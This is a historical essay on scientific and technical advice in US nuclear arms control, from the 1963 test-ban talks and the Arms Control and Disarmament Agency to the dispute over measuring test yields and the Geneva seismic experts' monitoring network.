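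Technical arguments did little to advance the comprehensive test-ban treaty that winter. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had privately called three acceptable. Kennedy thought the Senate would never approve so few after the United States had recently asked for 20. At talks in New York in January 1963, Foster and the British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, hinted that they could accept fewer inspections than before. They also wanted to discuss how inspectors would work and where to put unmanned seismographs, because fewer inspections might be enough if they were done better. The Soviet representatives would discuss only the number, apparently on orders, and the talks collapsed.

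The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Kennedy in March, suggesting that they send special envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev accepted the idea on 8 May. In a speech on 2 July he also accepted a ban on tests in the three environments and dropped his earlier condition of a moratorium on underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July and ended in agreement on 25 July. The negotiators worked from the limited-ban text that the Soviet delegation had rejected 11 months earlier.

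### Would the treaty have come later without the agency?

Goodby thinks that without the agency, the decisive steps would probably have waited until Kennedy's expected second term. He has consulted American and British archives, but he also took part in the events and wrote one of the documents he uses as evidence.

His best evidence comes from April 1963. Rusk wanted a declaration against spreading nuclear weapons, and Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, doubted that Khrushchev had time for a test ban. On 10 April Foster sent the White House a draft letter to Khrushchev, written by Goodby, which kept the test ban separate from other subjects. Kennedy drew on the draft when he telephoned Macmillan the next day. But the final letter, after changes Rusk had pressed for, described a declaration against spreading weapons as being as desirable as a test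 ban. On 24 April, the day the letter reached Khrushchev, Thompson wrote that the Soviet leader was "not going to move on the test ban issue at this time". Two weeks later Khrushchev agreed to receive the envoys.

Having the text ready seems to matter less. The agency produced a preliminary version within a few weeks, and the limited draft was short and caused little argument in Washington. Another office could probably have written something similar in the summer of 1963, although a delay might have mattered if Khrushchev's mood had changed again.

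Goodby also names other causes. He says the treaty would not have been concluded in 1963 without Kennedy's personal intervention, and he makes much the same claim for Macmillan's persistence as for the agency's. The Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev's quarrel with China and pressure from Soviet scientists all made agreement easier. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, Eisenhower was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954, and the test-ban question stalled. This suggests why a rival source of advice was useful, but the deadlock began to loosen in 1958, three years before the agency existed.

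Later writers do not settle how much the agency contributed to the test ban. Goodby and Koplow (2021), in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*, credit the agency with most of the success, but their source on the test ban is Goodby's own earlier essay. Krepon writes only that the agency's officials "contributed". On this evidence, the agency helped to keep the test ban a top priority in the spring of 1963 and may well have brought agreement some months sooner. It is less likely to have saved years, because Kennedy and Macmillan were both pressing for an agreement and Khrushchev had started to want one.

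### Scientists on delegations and in the drafting

Because the agency supported American delegations at all arms-control talks, the same specialist could study a problem in Washington, argue for a solution between departments and advise the negotiators abroad. Goodby and Koplow describe a staff of diplomats, military officers, lawyers, economists and scientists. A personnel-exchange law later helped the agency recruit chemists, biologists and physicists from universities for renewable two-year terms. Weapons laboratories also sent advisers, who remained laboratory employees, while the agency's own scientists worked for an organisation whose purpose was to reach and apply agreements.

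Treaty definitions needed both legal and technical skills, and scientists could help to shape them without writing the text. The 1963 treaty permits underground explosions unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state that conducts them. Whether a test does so depends on its depth, its yield and the rock around it. Neidle, a lawyer with technical colleagues at hand, wrote the text. At a National Security Council meeting on 9 July 1963, Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons, confirmed that the definition would allow American underground testing to continue.

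Congress later gave the agency more technical duties. The agency had to report on how well the United States could verify arms-control treaties, including major proposals still under negotiation. For many years it also led the drafting of statements on how new American weapons would affect the arms race.

By the 1980s technical papers also went through interagency groups, which were committees of officials from the relevant departments. One such paper, sent to Congress in 1984, concluded that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, because a ground-based missile aimed at a satellite could not be told apart from other space launches. An agency representative chaired the group on strategic defences, but Lind wrote that it was not uncommon for half of a group's voting members to come from the State Department. He thought the agency had formidable technical expertise but little influence.

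### How the agency lost influence

The first serious loss came during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union, known as SALT I, which ended in 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Gerard Smith, who had succeeded Foster as director, led the American delegation, but Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated privately from the White House without telling Smith or the secretary of state. Krepon says that Kissinger kept the government's experts busy with studies while he did the real negotiating himself.

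The agency had warned against leaving missiles with multiple warheads unrestricted, and the interim agreement did not restrict them. According to Krepon, it took another decade to control the consequences of the agreement's loopholes. Officials had heard the technical advice, but the delegation that might have acted on it was not conducting the decisive negotiation. The 1961 act still made Smith the president's principal adviser, but it could not ensure that the president heeded his advice.

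Nixon also considered the agency disloyal. After his re-election in 1972, his administration dismissed 20 per cent of the agency's employees and cut its budget by a third. The next director, Fred Iklé, was sceptical of arms control and brought in analysts who shared his views. Krepon dates the agency's split between supporters and opponents of strategic arms control to these years.

The choice of director became contentious. When President Carter nominated Paul Warnke in 1977, hard-liners attacked him, and the veteran negotiator Paul Nitze called his views "screwball". Warnke resigned in late 1978 to avoid endangering SALT II, the next treaty with Moscow. Under President Reagan, Democrats attacked Kenneth Adelman as an opponent of arms control, and his nomination only narrowly survived. Smith told The Christian Science Monitor in 1986 that the agency's influence had been "nil, maybe negative"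 for four years. Adelman replied that arms treaties did not guarantee peace and that Reagan had at least brought the Soviet Union to discuss real reductions. Early in Reagan's presidency, the agency usually sided with Pentagon officials who wanted to block agreements, so its staff's technical knowledge could be used to oppose arms control as well as to support it.

### Abolition

In December 1992 the State Department's inspector general reported that the agency had lost ground to other parts of the government. The hundreds of experts interviewed for the report disagreed on whether the agency still had a role, but the inspector general recommended reviving it around highly technical work such as dismantling the former Soviet arsenal. A study by Krepon and two colleagues also favoured revival, with a focus on the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The State Department wanted to absorb the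 agency, but Vice President Gore rejected a merger in February 1995.

Days later Tierney (1995), a former agency official, argued in *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the Cold War was over and that too little remained to negotiate to justify a separate body costing $61.2 million a year. He also thought it wrong for a government agency to advocate one solution to security problems. He wanted to give negotiations to the State Department, the destruction of weapons to the Pentagon and nuclear technical questions to the Energy Department, and to move some of the agency's verification experts to a small independent commission that advised the Senate. His point about the workload was weak at the time, since governments were still negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and finished it the following year.

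The agency was merged into the State Department on 1 April 1999 as part of a bargain over the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had helped to negotiate. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opposed the convention but agreed to let the full Senate vote on it if President Clinton accepted the merger. Congress replaced the word "Director" with "Secretary of State" in the U.S. Code. The secretary inherited the authority to run negotiations and sponsor research, but the president lost an adviser whose only subject was arms control.

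Opponents had long said that the agency wanted agreements whatever the terms and was lax about enforcing them. Its defenders, in Koplow's summary, replied that critics resented it because it was effective. That explanation fits Helms, who disliked the convention itself, better than it fits Tierney or the officials who wanted a simpler State Department. Goodby, who chaired the task force that planned the merger, thinks a small agency can prepare ideas before the president needs them and push larger departments to take a subject seriously. But he thinks it can also make responsibility unclear, offer poor career prospects and be run by people who oppose its purpose, which he believes happened at times.

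### Proposals for a successor

In 2017 Goodby proposed a cabinet-level agency for nuclear threats, with a director who would sit on the National Security Council. Four years later he and Koplow suggested a Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency that might also cover cyber operations and artificial intelligence. It would recruit scientists, keep them in one field for their whole careers, and support negotiators with analysis and staff.

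Goodby and Koplow left open whether a new agency should cover only nuclear weapons, how closely to tie it to the State Department, and whether it should carry out inspections. The original act had allowed inspections, but the original agency never took on large monitoring programmes, which would have overwhelmed it. They considered moving functions from the Energy and Defense departments into the new agency, but acknowledged that it would then lose the advantages of being small. They also offered the Biden administration a cheaper start, a special assistant to the president supported by existing offices. Their plan for a new agency would restore the director's access to the president, though that access had not protected Smith from Kissinger.

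### The State Department's technical staff today

Since 1999, administrations have repeatedly rearranged the agency's old functions inside the State Department. The Bush administration merged the arms-control and nonproliferation bureaus in 2005, and the Obama administration moved offices between bureaus in 2010. In July 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio combined the two bureaus that shared the work into a Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. He also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, whose subjects include hostile uses of AI. Before these changes, officials feared that staff cuts and retirements would cause the loss of specialised knowledge that senior decision-makers rely on (Kimball, *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, 2025).

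In *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, former State Department officials Schwartz and Wier (2025) supported the merger but thought money and staff would matter far more than the organisation chart. They also wrote that since 1999 presidents of both parties had often given important negotiations to special envoys, who sometimes ignored the department's own experts.

That July the department laid off more than 1,000 civil servants and nearly 250 foreign service officers, whose dismissals became final in May 2026. The department says it removed duplication and moved the important work to other offices (Hansler 2026, *As global crises multiply*). Alex Bell, a former State Department official, said the cuts removed key experts on nuclear testing, nuclear verification and ending the production of material for weapons. The news story that quotes her, reposted by the trade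 association OAIMA, says senior officials in charge of chemical weapons issues also lost their jobs. A retired nonproliferation official wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that the next generation of specialists was "in tatters", although the cuts had spared the writer's former office.

It is unclear how many scientists remain. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told senators about the new bureau's agreements, visa refusals and blocked shipments, but gave no figure for its technical staff. Thomas DiNanno is the under secretary who oversees both new bureaus. The department has also paid outside researchers for some of its technical knowledge, including seismic work for monitoring nuclear tests, and that programme was largest between 2018 and 2021.

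A month after the layoffs, the department still supplied most of the American biological weapons delegation in Geneva, although the delegation's science adviser came from the Energy Department. The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025), by critics of the cuts, therefore went too far, at least for biological weapons, in warning that nobody would be left with the experience to guide American work in bodies such as the Conference on Disarmament. DiNanno said that his staff were trying to create an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention "in the very near term".

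## 1974–2010: US weapons laboratories as advisers in nuclear talks

The arms control agency employed scientists, but the people who knew most about American warheads worked at three laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore designed the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineered most of the other parts of each weapon. The Atomic Energy Commission sponsored all three until 1975, and the Energy Department took them over in 1977. When American and Soviet diplomats set out to limit the size of tests, and later the number of missiles and warheads, they needed the laboratories' advice on what the United States would give up under a limit and whether anyone could verify compliance.

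### How laboratory staff joined the talks

Michael May, who directed Livermore from 1965 to 1971, is a good example of a weapons scientist who became an adviser. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) lists him as technical adviser to the team that negotiated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, and as a full member of the delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. He worked at Livermore from 1952 to 1988, apart from brief absences, according to *Michael M. May*, a page from CISAC, the Stanford centre he later helped to run. His biographers don't record what he told the negotiators in 1974, but few people were better placed to say which warheads the country could still develop under a given limit.

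Livermore later made this work a permanent job. May wrote *Laboratory and arms control* with three colleagues, including the laboratory's manager for arms control and the head of its research on treaty verification.

Laboratory staff also worked in Washington, where officials settled the delegations' instructions. The Livermore Lab Foundation reports that Tom Ramos, a Livermore weapons designer, helped prepare the energy secretary for the National Security Council meetings that decided the American position in the START talks on strategic missiles. Mark Mullen of Los Alamos spent two years at the Energy Department advising its arms-control director, and David Nokes of Sandia advised a Pentagon official on nuclear weapons safety, according to *Authors*, a set of biographies from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

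A delegation's instructions also bound its laboratory advisers, but their parent department helped clear such documents. After the 1974 treaty, for example, the State Department sent guidance on it to all American embassies. The Office of the Historian's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* shows that Pierce Corden of the arms control agency drafted the guidance and that an official of the Atomic Energy Commission was among those who cleared it.

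### The Moscow talks of 1974

In March 1974 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed to seek a ban on underground nuclear tests above a yield they had yet to choose. Two aides had earlier sent Kissinger the options in a memo marked "Completely Outside the System", which the Office of the Historian reproduces. The weapons laboratories probably had little say at that stage.

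They had more in May, when a delegation flew to Moscow. Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* gives the fullest American account. He was deputy to the chief negotiator, Ambassador Walter Stoessel. Nine members represented other agencies. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who had analysed Hardtack II, handled detection. Two university geophysicists, Lynn Sykes and Gene Herrin, served as "public members" who spoke for no agency. Ifft valued them as a check on entrenched government opinions, which he says were not always correct.

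The Soviet delegation depended more openly on its weapons makers. Its leader was a deputy minister from the ministry that built the bombs, and his colleague Aleksandr Zakharenkov ran the weapons complex. The Soviets introduced Zakharenkov as a professor at a research institute. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, Timerbaev (2007), who represented the foreign ministry at the talks, calls this a naive attempt to hide Zakharenkov's role.

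Scientists from either side could walk to the blackboard during a formal session and argue their case. Within three to five weeks the delegations had drafted a treaty and a protocol with a blank space for the limit. The protocol required each country to describe the geology of its test areas and to give the yield, date, depth and location of two past explosions in each area. With those figures the other country could calibrate its seismographs. But neither country had to hand over the data until both had ratified the treaty.

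### How the limit became 150 kilotons

Participants and historians disagree about how the yield limit was negotiated. Ernest Graves, an army general who oversaw the weapons programme at the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled in an oral history that the first proposal was 50 kilotons. He had the laboratories study it, and they concluded that such a low limit would make it hard to improve designs. He explained that if designers could test freely, they might get the same yield from half the weight, which would allow a smaller and cheaper missile. He credited these efforts with tripling the limit.

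According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the director of the arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 after learning overnight that the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, would accept nothing lower. William Hyland, a former Kissinger aide, gave Timerbaev a different account in 1984. He said that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons, that Kissinger and Gromyko had settled on 200, and that Nixon then proposed 150 at Kissinger's urging.

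Graves's account fits van der Vink and Paine's reasonably well, while Timerbaev heard his secondhand, ten years after the event. In all three, the weapons officials wanted a higher limit than other Americans did. None of them attributes the limit to what seismologists could measure. Van der Vink and Paine say that stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored a limit of 75 or 100 kilotons just as easily. The joint paper *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (June 1974) supports their view that the limit protected the weapons programme. In it, the Pentagon and the commission asked for a treaty that left room to modernise warheads.

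The laboratories also gained time for high-yield testing. Graves wanted 18 months of it before the limit applied, and got the money for it. The limit took effect nearly two years after the leaders signed the treaty in July 1974, though van der Vink and Paine attribute the delay to a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used to dig canals or storage caverns. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, told senators in 1987 that tests before the deadline had yielded enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles and a new bomb.

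### The dispute over Soviet yields

Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of about 150 kilotons. Measuring its size was harder. American analysts used the same kind of formula as in 1959, now fitted to explosions of known size in Nevada and the Sahara, and added a correction:

M = A + B log q + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants whose American values were secret. The correction allows for differences in the rock. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits them well, so a bomb there produces a stronger signal than the same bomb in Nevada. The Americans had known of the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

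The calibration data required by the 1974 protocol would have largely settled the size of the correction. But President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted to ban all tests, and the two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988. In the meantime, each said it was keeping to the limit.

The Air Force service that monitored foreign tests began reporting Soviet explosions well over the 150-kiloton limit in 1976, and the Carter administration protested privately. A year later the service's scientific panel accepted that the estimates should be lowered, but recommended only about half the reduction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. The smaller reduction made legal tests near the limit more likely to look illegal. From the early 1980s, the Reagan administration repeatedly accused the Soviet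 Union of "likely" violations.

Van der Vink and Paine report that, even with the best estimate of the correction for rock, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, but no more than random error would produce. Ifft says that British seismologists corrected for the rock better than the Americans did, and that the Americans finally accepted the lower British estimates. He adds that, as far as he knows, nobody has established whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit.

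Officials also misdescribed the random error. Seismologists in the 1980s called their method accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of readings of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Pentagon witnesses therefore told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that the chance of a 300-kiloton explosion reading 150 or less is under 1 in 40. By the same arithmetic, the chance of two 300-kiloton explosions in a row both reading 150 or less is under 1 in 1,600.

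The Pentagon's worry had some basis, though. A compliant 150-kiloton test would read above 220 kilotons about one time in seven, so a single high reading would prove little, and a cheat might get away with a test or two. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted that risk because one or two such tests would bring little military advantage and a long series would be detected. An error in the bias correction was more serious because it would shift every reading in the same direction. *Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, concluded that distant seismographs alone could not estimate yields accurately enough. Better calibration was one solution, but the Reagan administration preferred another.

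### CORRTEX

President Reagan called for new verification terms based on an American technique named CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the shaft that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes and shortens the cable, and instruments on the surface record how quickly this happens, in thousandths of a second. Analysts work out the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock. Specialists call this a hydrodynamic method.

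In August 1986 the administration predicted, based on four experiments in Nevada, that CORRTEX would be accurate to a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. The prediction applied only to explosions larger than 50 kilotons in kinds of rock where the Americans had experience of testing. According to van der Vink and Paine, officials often left out the condition about rock when they compared the methods in public. If the engineers misjudged the distance between bomb and cable by one metre, the estimate for a test near the limit would be wrong by about 50 kilotons.

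Analysts also had to choose which milliseconds of the record to use. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, one window of 4.5 milliseconds gave yield estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons, averaging 110. A narrower window gave an average of 60. The analysts knew from earlier tests in similar rock where to put the narrower window, but they would not have had that experience at an unfamiliar Soviet site.

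Seismologists could meanwhile reduce their own random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = exp(ln K / √Z)

Combining three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two therefore gives an estimate accurate to a factor of about 1.5. Recording all three kinds of wave well required stations inside the Soviet Union, and calibrating them would reduce the error further. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that hydrodynamic measurement would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement. Administration witnesses called the study flawed. When a House committee asked them for technical evidence, they supplied none, and the committee's chairman recorded this in a foreword to the published hearing.

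CORRTEX was also useless against secret tests, because someone has to drill the hole beforehand, so it could never police a complete ban. Some officials saw this as an advantage. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post on nuclear arms control, wrote in 1988 that opponents of a ban valued CORRTEX because time spent on it would delay demands for a ban.

### Private seismographs in Kazakhstan

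While the governments argued, an American environmental group found a way to put instruments near the Soviet test site. Frank von Hippel, one of the physicists involved, describes the episode in *Arms Control Physics* (1989). The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had stopped Soviet tests in August 1985, hoping the Americans would do the same. In September the physicist Evgeny Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet government might let outsiders monitor the halt. Velikhov was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had become a close adviser to Gorbachev, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

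Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) wrote to Reagan and Gorbachev early in 1986 to propose private seismic stations in both countries. The Soviet foreign ministry found the idea unacceptable. Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, suggested going through the Soviet Academy of Sciences instead. A workshop in Moscow that May compared three plans. Two of them needed help from the US government, so the participants chose the private one.

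The NRDC and the Academy agreed to set up three stations around each country's main test site. Less than two months later, American university seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan, about 100 kilometres from the Soviet site. Their early data showed how well seismic waves travelled through Soviet rock and how much background noise there was. The data could not settle the argument over yields, because the Soviet Union did not test again until February 1987.

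The political effect was larger. Von Hippel thinks the project did more than Gorbachev's halt in testing, because it showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors on its territory. Von Hippel was not a neutral judge, but an opponent of the project disliked it for much the same reason. Colonel Ed Nawrocki, an aide to the assistant defense secretary Richard Perle, said that their office had made verification its main public objection to a test ban, and that the NRDC was trying to undermine that objection.

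In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 official stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no data from Soviet tests. In April 1988 a consortium of American universities and the US Geological Survey began a joint programme with the Academy. By 1993 they were operating 11 stations on former Soviet territory and installing more.

### Two explosions in 1988

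The official negotiators were also stuck, because Washington insisted on CORRTEX and Moscow preferred seismographs. In 1987 senior specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories went to the talks in Geneva to help the diplomats, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The governments decided to try the methods on real explosions. Under the terms announced that December, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, each country would measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's site, using either method, and the methods that proved accurate would go into the treaties.

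The Joint Verification Experiment began in Nevada on 17 August 1988 with a test called Kearsarge. Reagan said that day that the purpose was to help the two countries agree on how to verify the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1988). According to a New York Times report reproduced in *Verification of Nuclear Arms Reductions* (Pregenzer and Dreicer, 2009), one Soviet team prepared for the test by lowering its own cables into a hole 11 metres from the shaft, more than 600 metres deep, that held the bomb. Another team set up instruments on the border between Nevada and California.

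The governments did not publish the results, but some reached the press. The Washington Post reported CORRTEX readings of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. The Soviet news agency TASS said Soviet seismographs had measured 140 kilotons. Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator and a former Los Alamos physicist, said the test was clearly below the limit.

Robinson could easily have been right. CORRTEX's supporters had promised accuracy within a factor of 1.3, and at that accuracy a reading of 163 kilotons is compatible with a true yield as low as 125. But the US government was asking people to excuse a high reading at its own site after years of treating high readings of Soviet tests as likely violations. A single explosion could not show which method was better, and nobody outside the two governments knew its true yield.

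On 14 September the Americans measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan, and each country again used its own hydrodynamic equipment, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The US government refused to release the yield, or the yields of five earlier tests that the Soviets had disclosed, although Soviet officials said they had no objection. Outsiders got a partial substitute in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. A Norwegian seismic station had measured one type of wave from four of these tests, and all four readings fell within a factor of 1.3. The sample was small, but it supported the case for seismographs.

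The experiment also changed how the scientists saw one another. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought personal contact with American nuclear physicists mattered more than the monitoring procedures. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and the Soviet laboratory at Snezhinsk had already met at the talks on peaceful explosions between 1974 and 1976, although the Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls the experiment the first chance for scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories to meet and work together.

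### The protocol of 1990

Robinson's team, which included many veterans of the American test programme, turned the results into a new protocol. Each country had to announce its tests in advance. For any test over 50 kilotons, the other country could drill a hole beside the shaft and measure the yield hydrodynamically, and for tests over 35 kilotons it could send inspectors. It could also record specified tests from three seismic stations on the testing country's territory. The stations for Soviet monitors of American tests were in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state.

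So the governments adopted both methods they had tried in 1988. The official seismic stations resembled those the NRDC had proposed, and the private project had shown that Moscow would accept such stations. But nobody has shown that the project caused the governments to adopt them. By February 1990 the American government had softened its charge of "likely" violations to a statement about what "past evidence suggested".

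The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it took effect on 11 December 1990. The last Soviet test was on 24 October, so the Americans never used the monitoring rights they had spent most of a decade negotiating. The Soviets, and then the Russians, monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992.

### The conflict of interest

Van der Vink and Paine blame the long delay on a conflict of interest in the institutions that judged whether a test ban could be verified, which did not want a ban. Paine also had a side in the dispute, since he worked for the NRDC. Most of their examples of misleading claims come from the Pentagon and the White House, not from laboratory scientists.

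The laboratories still had a clear interest in the outcome. Carter took office in 1977 wanting a permanent ban on all nuclear tests (Leonard 2017). The laboratory directors opposed it, arguing that they needed some tests to be sure the country's warheads still worked. They were the people best qualified to judge this, but a ban would also have ended much of their laboratories' work, and secrecy made it hard for outsiders to check their reasoning. Export controls were another obstacle. In 1979 the Americans proposed putting a US seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviets accepted. After the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan, new export controls stopped Washington from supplying the equipment. The talks lapsed, and Reagan did not revive them.

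Negotiators needed the laboratories. University seismologists could challenge the government's estimates of Soviet yields, because they had learned the same science by studying earthquakes and foreign stations recorded the same waves. But there was no comparable outside profession for warhead design. Pregenzer of Sandia and Dreicer of Livermore list other contributions, including satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and the monitoring system that Americans installed at the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Their list comes from the laboratories themselves, but it is hard to think of another body that could have supplied all of this.

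Private scientists also worked on detecting warheads. The START negotiators disagreed over whether limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea could be verified, and the US Navy opposed any inspection of its ships. In July 1989 a team of physicists recruited by the NRDC placed a radiation detector on a missile launcher aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. In about 20 minutes they found clear signs of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 through eight centimetres of steel. The launcher was unshielded and stood in the open, so the result was weak evidence that detectors could find warheads a navy wanted to hide. It did show that a cooperative Soviet government could give outsiders the kind of access previously reserved for its own technicians.

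The laboratories' advice still mattered in 2010, when the Senate considered New START, a treaty that reduced deployed American and Russian strategic warheads without restricting the upkeep of those that remained. On 15 July the directors of all three laboratories told two Senate committees that the treaty would not stop them keeping the arsenal safe and reliable. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *National Labs* (2010), a favourable account by an advocacy group, shows that much of the questioning was about money. The directors pointed out that funding for nuclear weapons work had fallen every year from 2006 until 2010, and they praised the administration's plan to increase it over the next decade.

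Senator John McCain cited a letter in which ten former laboratory directors criticised a related policy, the administration's strong preference for refurbishing old warheads over replacing them. Livermore's director, George Miller, said their concern was legitimate but the situation was workable. The Senate approved the treaty that December. The directors' testimony removed a technical objection that a hesitant senator might have raised, but it is uncertain whether it changed any votes.

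In 1974 the laboratories won a higher limit, time for more tests and money to carry them out. In the late 1970s their directors opposed a treaty that threatened the laboratories' work. In 2010 the laboratories supported a treaty that left their work intact while their budget was rising. The advice suited the laboratories each time, though it may also have been sincere and technically sound.

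## 1976–1996: the Group of Scientific Experts and the nuclear test-ban treaty

Each weapons laboratory advised one government, but seismologists could share most of their work with foreign colleagues. From 1976 to 1996, seismologists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries met in Geneva to design and test a system for monitoring a complete ban on nuclear tests. For most of those years, governments were not negotiating such a ban.

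### A standing group with a narrow task

After the split of 1959, scientists still attended occasional expert meetings at the Geneva disarmament conference (now the Conference on Disarmament). Rodolfo Console, an Italian seismologist, attended the last of these on 10 July 1973, where five delegations presented seven papers. According to his account in *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), two young researchers from Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded afterwards that one-off meetings would not lead to anything concrete. They wanted a group that worked continuously, with a mandate from governments and a consistent agenda.

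Sweden proposed the idea to the conference in the spring of 1976, and on 22 July the conference created what became known as the Group of Scientific Experts. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019), Sweden hoped for at least partial progress while governments still disagreed about whether a ban was verifiable.

The conference asked the experts to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links for sending data, and the centres that would process it, including their cost. It didn't ask them whether governments should ban tests or how many inspections a ban would need. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, writes that the conference restricted the group to seismology "for political reasons". The experts of 1958 had also studied methods other than seismology.

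Governments named the experts. Twenty-one member states and six invited states took part in at least one of the first four sessions, including the United States, the Soviet Union, both Germanys, India and Pakistan. According to Console's list, Britain, the Soviet Union and all the Soviet allies in the group except Romania missed the first session.

The group met for about four weeks a year. After each session it sent the conference a progress report, and every few years a full report that all the experts had to accept. For one full report, the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), five study groups condensed more than 100 informal papers. The experts put the results of national studies in seven appendices that needed nobody else's agreement, so that the consensus rule would not let one expert block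 data.

Sometimes the diplomats went to the scientists. In June 1985 the Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR held a workshop for the whole conference, where 84 participants from 41 countries saw a new seismic array. An array is a cluster of seismometers whose recordings analysts add together to bring out weak signals. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the workshop gave the group's work new inspiration.

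### The trials of 1984, 1991 and 1995

In March 1978 the experts proposed a network of more than 50 stations, several international data centres, and data exchange over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications system, which national weather services already used. They divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short list of readings for each signal, such as its arrival time, frequency and amplitude. Level II was the recorded wave, which took up far more space, so a station would send it only when someone asked about a particular event.

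The group began with a small exchange of Level I readings in 1980 and 1981 and found that the weather network could deliver them quickly and without errors. Technical problems also came up, and the group asked for a larger test.

That test ran from 15 October to 14 December 1984. Twenty-seven countries joined at first, and ten more followed after the group appealed for participants. Staff at 75 stations in these 37 countries extracted readings and sent them through national offices to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Each centre compiled bulletins of seismic events and asked for missing or garbled messages to be resent. Participants kept logs in a format drawn up before the trial so that they could compare results afterwards.

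The main weakness was coverage. Stations took part only where governments offered them, and the experts acknowledged that they were very unevenly spread. Parts of the weather network therefore went untested, and the centres handled fewer earthquakes than a finished system would. Level I data also had a limitation that the seismologists of 1959 would have recognised. A centre that received only readings could not check them against the original trace.

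According to the Conference on Disarmament (1991), the experts agreed in 1987 to add waveforms to their next trial, which they carried out in 1991 with about as many participants as before. Canberra became a fourth centre, and direct computer links connected all four. By Console's figures, the group now exchanged about three megabytes a day by satellite, whereas stations in the 1970s had sent only bulletins by telex.

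The 1991 trial led the experts to replace the four centres with one, which faster computers and better links had made practical. They also divided the stations into about 50 primary ones, which would send digital data continuously, and 100 or more auxiliary ones, which would send it on request.

| | 1984 | 1991 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 37 | About the same | 60 by August 1996 |
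| Stations | 75 | About the same | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
| Data | Level I readings | Readings and some waveforms | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, others on request |
| International centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington | The same three and Canberra | One, in Arlington, Virginia |

The last trial began full operation on 1 January 1995 and continued until early 2000, when the treaty organisation in Vienna took over. The Arlington centre handled about ten times as much data as any earlier seismic monitoring system. Its reviewed bulletins eventually listed 99,212 events, or roughly 50 a day. The experts asked people who understood the system but didn't run it to evaluate its performance.

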